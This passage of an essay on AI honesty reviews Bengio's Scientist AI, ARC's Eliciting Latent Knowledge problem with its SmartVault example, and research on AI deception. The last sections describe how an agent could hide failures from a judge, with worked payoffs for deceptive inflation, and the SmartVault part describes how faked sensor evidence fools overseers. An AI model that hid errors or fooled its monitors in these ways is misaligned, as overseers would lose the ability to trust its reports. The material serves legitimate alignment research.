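If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must not change the score. An objective that rewards predictors for bringing about one of them fails this test.

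Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the forecast affects which way it goes. The setup is symmetrical around zero. If a consequence-invariant predictor pushes the number towards +5 when it is on one side of zero, it must push equally hard towards −5 when the number is on the other side. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse for realistic cases.

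### The safety bound

Even if nothing in training rewards manipulation, a manipulative predictor could emerge by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. They measure this risk with the ideal posterior, so a hazard with no evidence in the training data would not count.

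They then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar values of J, so that each band contains predictors about equally far from the ideal. Two quantities matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random.
- C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share within any band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

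probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The theorem holds because, within each band, the share of dangerous predictors starts at R_shell or less and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share in every band is therefore at most the product of the two, and so is the average across bands. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were instead a billion, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 1.

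The argument therefore depends on both numbers being small enough. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

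Treating errors as independent is a poor approximation for a neural network, because it uses the same parameters to answer every question. If a network wrongly learned that a certain style of conversation is harmless, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors would then be closer to the share that had learned the mistake. Bengio and colleagues concede a related point in an appendix, that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect J.

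For C_bad, they argue that no training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental correlation. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong such correlations are. Neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't show that the value is right.

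| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if C_bad exists | Proved |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Overconfident answers become rare with enough training | Proved, assuming that the predictor converges on the posterior |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
| Facts explain what people say better than records of speech alone | Argued |
| Factual questions keep their intended meaning | Argued |
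| The ideal posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

In the press release for its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

### What the design gives up

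Scientist AI is compatible with much of the research on world models. LeCun's colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 robot planner on existing video, and a predictor could learn from such recordings too. But Scientist AI conflicts with the approach of Silver and Sutton, who want agents to learn from the measured results of their own actions. Bengio and colleagues forbid this for the predictor because it would reward the predictor for the effects of its answers.

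The health assistant from the previous section learned to exaggerate its user's progress. Under LawZero's rules, developers could record its praise and the user's later heart rate, and add both to the data for a future training run. The next predictor would learn that exaggeration works, but nothing would reward it for exaggerating.

A business may find the rule hard to follow. If a company retires the versions of a predictor that customers dislike and builds on the ones they enjoy, it is selecting predictors by the effects of their answers, even if each training run follows the rule. The design prohibits this too, but a company competing for customers would have a strong reason to do it.

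The rule may also limit what the system can learn. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical essay, argues that understanding causes requires action, so a passive predictor will always lag behind systems that explore. A correlation may have several causal explanations, or may reflect how the data was selected, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right without causal assumptions or an experiment.

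One reader replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system relying on such descriptions would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

Bengio gave a better reply in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He said that the predictor can learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. For example, a report of a randomised medical trial shows what followed when researchers assigned a treatment at random. A reader can learn about causes from the report without having run the trial, and in the same way the predictor needs data about actions but doesn't have to take those actions itself.

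This answers the objection in principle but leaves a practical limitation, because the records cover only experiments that people have run. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past data equally well, Scientist AI averages their predictions and does not try to find out which is right. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could build an agent on top of the predictor to choose informative experiments, with the guardrail blocking harmful ones. That might solve the problem, but the system would then include an agent again, and the published safety bound covers only the predictor.

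Tools raise a similar issue. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold run searches, rewrite the results as it would any other source, and pass them to the predictor as extra context. They don't allow training that teaches the predictor to steer the world through its tool calls.

### No test of the predictor yet

LawZero has not reported any experiment that tests whether the predictor is honest. In November 2026, its publications page, *Research*, described one experiment, which was on existing language models. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed a sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could often identify it perfectly. The result bears on whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it doesn't show whether contextualisation or consequence-invariant training works.

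Much of the system still has to be built. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components. A November magazine article, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, describes the system as still being built.

Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment to 80,000 Hours. The first trains small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch. The second continues training an existing model with the new objective and the rewritten data, then measures whether it becomes less deceptive without losing ability. The second would be cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply, because it depends on starting with a random network.

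Researchers could run some tests before the system is finished. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, then checking whether the answers differ in the right way. They also propose checking that paraphrasing or translating a question doesn't change the answer. Passing these tests would support the claim that factual questions keep their meaning, but only for the subjects tested.

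### Confident answers and withheld knowledge

LawZero hopes to guarantee something weaker than complete openness. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a predictor that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. It may answer "unknown" even when it has the information to do better. But he argued that if it has enough data and computing power, people can trust it when it confidently answers "true" or "false".

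The 2026 paper makes this more precise. An answer counts as overconfident if the predictor is nearly certain and the ideal posterior is not. With the tolerance set at 10%, this happens when

- Q is above 95% but Pₙ is below 90%, or
- Q is below 5% but Pₙ is above 10%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that such answers become vanishingly rare among the questions people actually ask, if the predictor converges on the posterior for almost all of those questions. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, since a predictor that matches the posterior can't be much more confident than the posterior is. The result is also asymptotic. It describes what happens as training continues without limit, so we can't use it to work out how much training is enough. And even the ideal posterior can be confident and wrong if the data are misleading.

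The asymmetry is useful for a guardrail. The system can block any action that the predictor isn't sure is safe, so if the predictor withholds knowledge, the result is excessive caution rather than disaster. Most questions about harm have no certain answer, but Bengio pointed out that they can be rephrased. Whether an accident will happen is uncertain, but the claim that its posterior probability lies between 90% and 95% is either true or false, and the system could in principle work out which.

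This guarantee is less useful to a user who wants to know everything relevant. An explicit "unknown" is better than saying nothing, as the agents in the first section did about the files they hadn't opened, because it tells the user that something is missing. But it would not tell the user whether the system lacked the information or had failed to report it.

This is part of a wider problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out internally. Critics argue that Scientist AI can't avoid having to solve it. Suppose the predictor confidently rates a new chemical process as safe, for reasons no human understands. It may have discovered something, or it may be wrong in a way that training never exposed. Its overseers would see the same confident answer in both cases. They could block any action that would be harmful under some plausible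 hypothesis. But one plausible hypothesis is that harm follows whenever humans would be confused, and a guardrail that accounted for this hypothesis would block most of the actions people need help with.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their system must reason through statements in ordinary language. The Explainer proposes the statements, the predictor gives each one a probability, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion would create inconsistencies, which training penalises. They accept that the network could still have beliefs it can't put into words, and that this would not violate their definition of caution. They argue that such beliefs could cause serious harm only by producing the coordinated errors that the safety bound makes unlikely. This argument depends on R_shell and C_bad being small, which nobody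 has shown.

The reply also assumes that the predictor understands a factual question as people intend it. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of these hidden variables could drift. One reason to worry is that every record in factual form is something people were able to measure, compute or prove, so a predictor could fit those records by learning either what is true or what a careful human checker would accept. Bengio acknowledged that, in the worst case, the system might state only what humans could have deduced. As long as the checkers were right, it would merely be withholding information. But if a faulty or tampered-with sensor misled them, a predictor that had learned to answer as they would could act as a human simulator and repeat their mistake with full confidence.

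## The case that a better world model leaves the reporting problem unsolved

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how ordinary training could produce a human simulator, a system that gives people the answers they would have reached themselves.

The argument assumes that grounding has already succeeded. The imagined system has learned from sensor data, can foresee the effects of its actions, and predicts very accurately what its cameras will show. The difficulty is getting it to report what it has worked out.

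### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has cameras, other sensors and a great many devices, such as doors and traps, that its owners don't know how to operate. An AI system operates them as follows:

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow.
2. People watch such videos and judge how good the outcomes look. Another model learns to predict their judgements.
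3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions, looking for one whose predicted video would earn a high rating.
4. The building carries out the best sequence.

The robot planner built on V-JEPA 2 works in much the same way, except that it compares its predictions with an image of the goal instead of a human rating.

People can judge the predicted video, but many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. One sequence might catch the robber. Another might block the camera with a screen showing the diamond, or swap the diamond for a fake. The predicted video looks equally good in all three cases.

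Searching for plans makes this worse. Suppose that, against a skilled robber, the search finds ten plans that end with a video of the diamond on its pedestal. Two protect the diamond, and the other eight only fake the video. If the search can't tell them apart and picks at random, it will choose a fake 80% of the time. This can happen without any intent to deceive the owners, because the search selects for videos that look good.

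Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor still "knows" about the screen, because it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the screen was up unless something in its computation represented the screen. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they look for a feature of the computation that tracks the fact and helps make the predictions accurate. This is close to the modest sense of "know" in the first section. They limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

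If the owners could ask the predictor that question and get a true answer, they could reject all eight fakes without understanding how any of them worked.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Most of the predictor's computation works out what is happening, and a final stage turns the result into video. The obvious way to ask the predictor what is happening is to add a reporter, a second final stage that draws on the same computation but answers questions in words. Developers can train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the facts. For example, they could have a weaker AI operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly.

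To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Once some values are known, the net gives probabilities for the rest.

The two nets may contain different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country".

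Two quite different reporters could now answer the training questions:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into the person's variables. To locate the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds the ones the diamond occupies and checks which of the person's categories they fall into.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

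The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever a person can tell what happened. When a person can't, the direct translator gives the predictor's answer, while the human simulator gives the person's mistaken one.

### A worked example

Suppose developers correctly label 1,000 cases and use them to train the reporter. The finished system then encounters 50 cases in which a screen hides a theft that nobody watching could detect.

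| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases answered correctly, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Undetectable thefts reported, out of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Answers that match the labels if 10 labels are wrong | 990 | 1,000 |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce

reporter loss = (answers that differ from the label) ÷ (number of labelled cases).

Both reporters have a loss of 0/1,000 = 0, so the training data don't distinguish between them. The 50 thefts would, but nobody knows to label them "stolen" and add them to the training set.

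A better predictor doesn't change this. Suppose its error in predicting the camera falls from 5% to 1%. The labels stay the same, and both reporters already match every one, so both losses remain at zero. In the 50 thefts, the human simulator now receives a more accurate prediction of the picture on the screen, which still shows a diamond, so it still answers that the diamond is safe. A better predictor may also represent thefts that a weaker one would have missed. That would make the direct translator more useful, but both reporters would still have the same training loss.

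In the first section's arithmetic, b was the share of beliefs that are true, and h was the share of answers that match belief. Here b is 1 across all 1,050 cases. For the human simulator, h is 1 in the labelled cases and 0 in the thefts. In that arithmetic, b and h were independent of each other and the same for every question, but here h depends on whether a person could have found the answer without the system's help.

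The last row of the table shows the effect of imperfect labels. Suppose the people labelling the data were fooled in 10 of the 1,000 cases. The direct translator's answers differ from the labels in those 10 cases, so it has a loss of 1%. The human simulator makes the same 10 mistakes and keeps its loss of zero, so training now favours it. This applies only to mistakes that follow a pattern, since the human simulator could not predict a random slip.

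Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with errors in the labels. They could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and recheck any label that has an unusually large effect on the reporter. They could also tolerate some errors if the direct translator could be learned from 10,000 examples, since an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would then do little harm. The rate in the example is 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

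Even perfect labels leave the two reporters tied, and most of the report is about how to break the tie.

### Better data and more sensors

Christiano and colleagues examine each remedy through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a world is likely.

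A person can produce better labels by operating the vault, trying to fool observers, and then labelling what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it.

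The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. The reporter would then match every label a human operator could supply, but it would still miss an attack that relied on undiscovered physics, such as an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects, which would let people label a wider range of cases. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the same is true of the vault, the predictor may use facts that even the best-assisted person has not learned. ARC asks for a method that adds only a little to the cost of training, because it fears that developers would otherwise choose a cheaper and less honest system.

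More sensors would also help up to a point. Cameras could film one another, and a scale under the pedestal could weigh the diamond. A plan would then have to fool all of them at once. If this cut the number of undetectable thefts from 50 to 5, the owners would be much safer. But the human simulator would still report none of the five, because it would answer as a person who had seen all the sensor readings would. Christiano and colleagues also dislike that owners would keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

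This limits what grounding can do for honesty. More sensor data lets people check more things, but it doesn't affect how the system reports the things they still can't check.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If data can't separate the two reporters, developers could add a penalty for some feature that only the human simulator has. Training would then minimise

total loss = reporter loss + λ × penalty,

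where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When both reporters have a loss of zero, the penalty decides between them.

Penalising complexity is a natural way to favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to the ones people use. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a million bits to describe. If the mapping takes 200,000 bits, the penalty favours the direct translator. But the mapping may grow as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed. If it reaches 5 million bits while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, the penalty favours the human simulator.

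In this case, a better world model would make honesty harder to obtain. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, so its length grows more slowly.

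Penalising computing time looks better. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to infer it from the evidence from scratch. The breaker replies that looking things up may be slow in a network with 10 trillion variables. Christiano and colleagues consider this reply weaker than their others, because they can't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage.

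Another idea uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that relies on it is suspect. A direct translator could answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. But suppose that a robber first rigs the camera so that nobody will notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is decided, so a reporter rewarded for answering early could learn to answer "safe" once the camera is rigged.

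Developers could also compare answers across cases. If two robberies are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is not reporting everything the model knows. But a more sophisticated reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks a person can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would sometimes be easier than translating the model's knowledge directly, though they describe their argument as far from watertight.

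### What the prize entries added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new solutions. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. An entry could win if it handled the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of winning entries.

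Several entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. Suppose two situations produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, because it uses only what a person could see, while the direct translator gives different answers. A reward for variation should therefore favour the direct translator.

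ARC replied that a reporter could vary its answers without making them more accurate. Suppose a person who sees a normal-looking video thinks there is a 2% chance it is fake. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "fake" 2% of the time. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state, but not on what happened to the diamond. On average, it would report one of the 50 undetectable thefts, and it would raise false alarms at the same rate when the diamond was safe.

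A related group of entries rewarded the reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be of little use, but the reporter could turn its answers into a code. If people can't tell what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter could use its answers about the moon to send any message.

Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, suggested penalising sudden changes in the answers. In a series of robberies where the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of video, the thefts are almost identical, but the human simulator switches suddenly from "stolen" to "safe" when the screen becomes too fast to see. But the predictor may represent the world in a form where small changes matter a great deal. If it uses something like sentences, adding "not" barely changes the text but reverses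 the meaning, so an accurate translation would also change suddenly.

Other entrants wanted to train on the answers of increasingly careful judges, and hoped the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might learn to simulate a judge who is better than any in the data but can still be fooled. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model which level applies, to try to draw out the answers an ideal evaluator would want. Experiments can show how far training on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't, whereas ARC's game shows only that it might not.

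### Finding human concepts in an alien model

Many of these counterexamples rely on the direct translator being long, slow or hard to find, which depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from ours. An ontology is the set of basic things someone uses to describe the world, and ontology identification is the problem of finding human concepts in a model with a different ontology.

If the predictor has a variable that means "diamond in the vault", the reporter only has to read it. The reporter has to identify the diamond from lower-level data if the predictor tracks atoms instead. The predictor could also work at a higher level than people do, for example by forecasting the course of a society from laws about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where the computation doesn't divide into parts that a person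 would recognise as concepts.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, this model would not represent familiar objects. People could use it to forecast a video perfectly and still have no idea whether the forecast involved a diamond.

A solution would not have to teach people the predictor's ontology. Suppose that a predictor represents only physical fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. The right answer is normally yes, even though the predictor has no concept of a chair. But if a thief has swapped the chair for a copy, the explanation "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false. The reporter needs to distinguish these two histories.

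Unlike Harnad's learner in the second section, whose symbols had no connection to the world, the SmartVault has an internal picture that is closely tied to the world. It lacks a reliable connection between that picture and the words people use.

### Does practice need a worst-case guarantee?

ARC rejects a method if it would fail in any world the breaker can coherently describe. Most engineering has a lower standard, and a developer would want to know how often training real networks produces a human simulator. ARC does not estimate this in its 2021 report. It even calls the simplest method plausible, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

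In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano suggested small test versions of the problem. In one, a robot on a grid protects a diamond that sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. He saw very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn there than the direct translator. The worst case requires a predictor whose concepts are far from human ones, and small models of simple worlds may not have such concepts.

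Language models are a less clear case. They learn from human writing, so many of their concepts probably resemble ours, which should make translation easier. But pretraining also teaches them to predict what people would write, which is close to what the human simulator does. Christiano and colleagues thought models might become harder to understand as they reached and surpassed human abilities. It would then become increasingly unclear whether a model's words expressed its own conclusions or its prediction of what a person would say.

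ARC has two reasons for insisting on the worst case. First, a method that relies on people understanding what an AI is doing could stop working soon after AI systems surpass people in important areas, leaving little time to replace it. Second, the failure would be hard to see. In the worked example, if the owners had installed the human simulator, its answers would always match what they believed. They would not discover the problem unless a hidden theft later came to light.

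Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by running tests where they know a fact and hide it from the judge. Such tests can show whether training produces human simulators in today's models, but not whether it will in models whose knowledge exceeds the researchers' own.

Developers could also avoid building anything like the SmartVault. Its search over incomprehensible plans makes the 50 thefts likely, and a system that only answered questions would not search this way. Scientist AI leaves out this search, though its predictor may still answer "unknown" when it has the information to give a better answer. Christiano and colleagues agree that avoiding such systems would remove the risk, but they doubt that everyone would avoid them if searching over plans turned out to be very effective.

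Their argument therefore shows that accurate prediction and perfect answers to checkable questions do not guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training usually produces a dishonest one.

### Might good models share our concepts?

The case for optimism about translation is that the structure of the world may make certain concepts useful to any system that predicts it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls these concepts natural abstractions. For example, a litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but almost all its effects on distant objects depend on a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure. A system that represents those quantities can predict these effects with little computation. Wentworth hypothesises that much of the world is like this, so people and AI systems will tend to arrive at the same concepts.

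If he is right, a good predictor will probably represent something like a diamond, because one object in one place explains many observations. The dictionary would then be short, and the penalty on complexity would favour the direct translator after all. Better world models could also make translation easier, if more accurate models converged on the same concepts.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea for neural networks, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that, as models improve, their internal representations converge on a single representation that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This is supposed to happen even when one model learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues tested it by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

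A simple version of such a test uses a set of captioned pictures. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each item, the researcher lists its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. If four do, the overlap for that item is 40%. The hypothesis predicts that overlap will rise as the models get better.

Later tests support only part of the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the measures exaggerate the trend. Larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, and so can comparisons that combine many layers. The study therefore compared each score with scores from shuffled items, which show how much similarity would arise by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)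 reports that, after this correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall shape but remained clear for overlap between neighbours. The models' representations became more alike in which items are close together, but not in how far apart items are.

Even the overlap result depends on how researchers measure it. *Back into Plato's Cave*, a critique, found that neighbour overlap collapses when the test set becomes much larger, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses this critique and attributes the collapse at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours. In a set of 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog may be other dogs. In a set of millions, they may all be dogs of one breed in the same pose, and two models can have different neighbours at that level of detail even if both group dogs together.

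This evidence bears only loosely on the SmartVault. A model that places a real diamond right next to a perfect fake could score well on neighbour overlap, but the owners need it to tell the two apart. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar internal structure does not show that two models represent the same things. Most of the tests have also used still images and text. The SmartVault uses a model that predicts the results of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers had hardly examined models of that kind.

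Shared concepts would not solve the reporting problem even if researchers found them in every good model. People act on their beliefs, so the concept of what a person believes is also useful for predicting the world. A predictor that models people would contain much of what a human simulator needs, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse it. Systematic errors in the labels would still favour the human simulator. Natural abstractions would make the direct translator easier to find, but training would not always favour it.

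### What ARC has concluded since

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He also saw a 25% chance of progress within a year that would substantially change the outlook.

In late 2022, ARC next tried to do without a reporter, using an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers start with a set of cases in which the diamond stayed in the vault and nobody tampered with anything. They look for an explanation of why the predictor's videos keep showing a diamond. The explanation might be that light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms into a working camera. When the predictor's video for a new plan shows the diamond, they check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber has put up a screen, the light comes from the screen instead, so the explanation fails.

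The method would not require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts, but it needs a precise account of what an explanation is, and ARC did not have one. It also has to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. If the vault stops a robber with a device that never appeared in the original cases, the method might raise a false alarm because the diamond is safe for an unusual reason.

By October 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had stopped pursuing most of the ideas in the original report, as its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* explains. Anomaly detection then lost priority too. In June 2026, Michael Winer described it as "mostly on the back burner" in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives his personal view. He wrote that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many colleagues remained optimistic.

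ARC now works mainly on estimating how a network will behave from its parameters rather than from samples of its behaviour. One of its algorithms estimates the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs, and for typical networks it does so more efficiently than running the network on many examples. ARC's guiding rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, 1,000 correct answers in the SmartVault are no evidence about the 50 thefts. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a powerful model would do something catastrophic, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Winer lists several things the approach still lacks, including a way to identify the structure that training adds to a network.

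In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he came back to lead ARC. He is confident that everything a neural network does has an explanation that people could in principle find, but he gives less than even odds that finding these explanations will be practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

Christiano also estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By that estimate, developers will probably not need a worst-case solution before then. But he adds that methods that could work in principle may still fail because developers apply them badly.

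## The case that a better world model makes a better deceiver

The human simulator misleads people because training rewarded it for agreeing with them. A system that would benefit from people believing something false could use the same knowledge of people to convince them of it. In that case, grounding might make dishonesty worse by supplying abilities that deception needs.

Suppose an agent fails to back up a company's database and would benefit if its manager believed the backup had succeeded. The agent has to know that the backup failed, or its false report is only a mistake. It has to know that the manager reads a daily summary and never opens the log, or the manager may catch it. It also has to predict that the manager will take a summary that mentions no errors to mean the backup worked. A mistake on any of these points could spoil the deception, and a better world model makes such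 mistakes less likely.

### What a deceiver has to be able to do

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes these requirements in more detail. It defines deception by its effects. A system sends a signal that leads the recipient to form a belief different from the system's own. The recipient then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action brings the system an actual or potential benefit. The definition does not require an intention to mislead. It excludes hallucination, because the system gains nothing from the recipient's response. Chen and colleagues attribute hallucination to a lack of ability, but say that deception often emerges with advanced abilities. If they are right, progress could reduce hallucination while increasing deception.

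They list nine abilities that support deception. World-modelling lets a system compare the consequences of different messages. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, lets it predict how a listener will interpret each one. Self-knowledge helps it hide its weaknesses, and situational awareness helps it recognise when someone is watching. Long-term planning, strategic reasoning and steady pursuit of goals let it keep a false story consistent over a long task. Persuasion and tool use let it carry out the plan, for instance by altering a log.

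An honest teacher or negotiator needs most of these abilities too. Chen and colleagues say that, besides ability, deception requires an incentive, which usually comes from training, and a trigger, such as a gap in supervision. They also make a much stronger claim, that developers cannot remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence. They illustrate this claim with a Möbius strip but do not test it.

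### Training on what the judge can see

Ordinary training can give an AI system an incentive to deceive. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human preferences, in which a person compares pairs of attempts at a task. Earlier analyses assumed that the person saw everything that happened. Lang and colleagues study partial observability, where the agent sees the whole situation but the person sees only part of it.

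Let s be everything that happened in one attempt, G(s) its true value, and O(s) the part that the judge sees. The judge uses O(s) to form a belief, B, about what really happened, and so values the attempt at

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over every course of events, s′, that might have taken place. The judge is more likely to prefer an attempt the further its G_obs exceeds that of the alternative. Standard training recovers G_obs from these choices and treats it as the true value.

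A policy, π, is an agent's way of choosing actions. People want the policy with the highest true value,

J(π) = average of G(s) when the agent follows π,

but training rewards the policy that looks best to the judge:

J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) when the agent follows π.

For any attempt, the judge's overestimate is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)). Lang and colleagues say that a policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if

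- its average E⁺ is higher, and
- its J_obs is higher.

In other words, the judge overestimates the agent's work by more, and the agent earns a higher reward.

Partial observability can also cause the opposite problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. An agent may do worse work because it spends effort on proving that the work is good. For example, it might print a long log that nobody wants because the judge would otherwise suspect it of skipping a step. Lang and colleagues prove that if no policy both looks best and is best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

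Their main example is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. If the judge isn't suspicious enough of an error-free log, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent stopped hiding them when the judge's suspicion reached the level the theory predicted.

### A worked example

Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The judge sees every failure unless the agent hides it, and hiding works with probability d. If the judge takes a clean log to mean success, then

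- an agent that reports failures earns p on average;
- an agent that tries to hide them earns p + (1 − p)d.

The gain from hiding is (1 − p)d. The true value of the work stays at p, so the whole gain comes from the judge overestimating the work, which makes it deceptive inflation. The last column of the table adds a penalty of 3 points whenever the judge catches an attempt to hide a failure. The gain then becomes (1 − p)[d − 3(1 − d)].

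| True success (p) | Hiding works (d) | Reward for reporting | Reward for hiding, no fine | Gain, no fine | Gain with a fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.095 | 0.08 |

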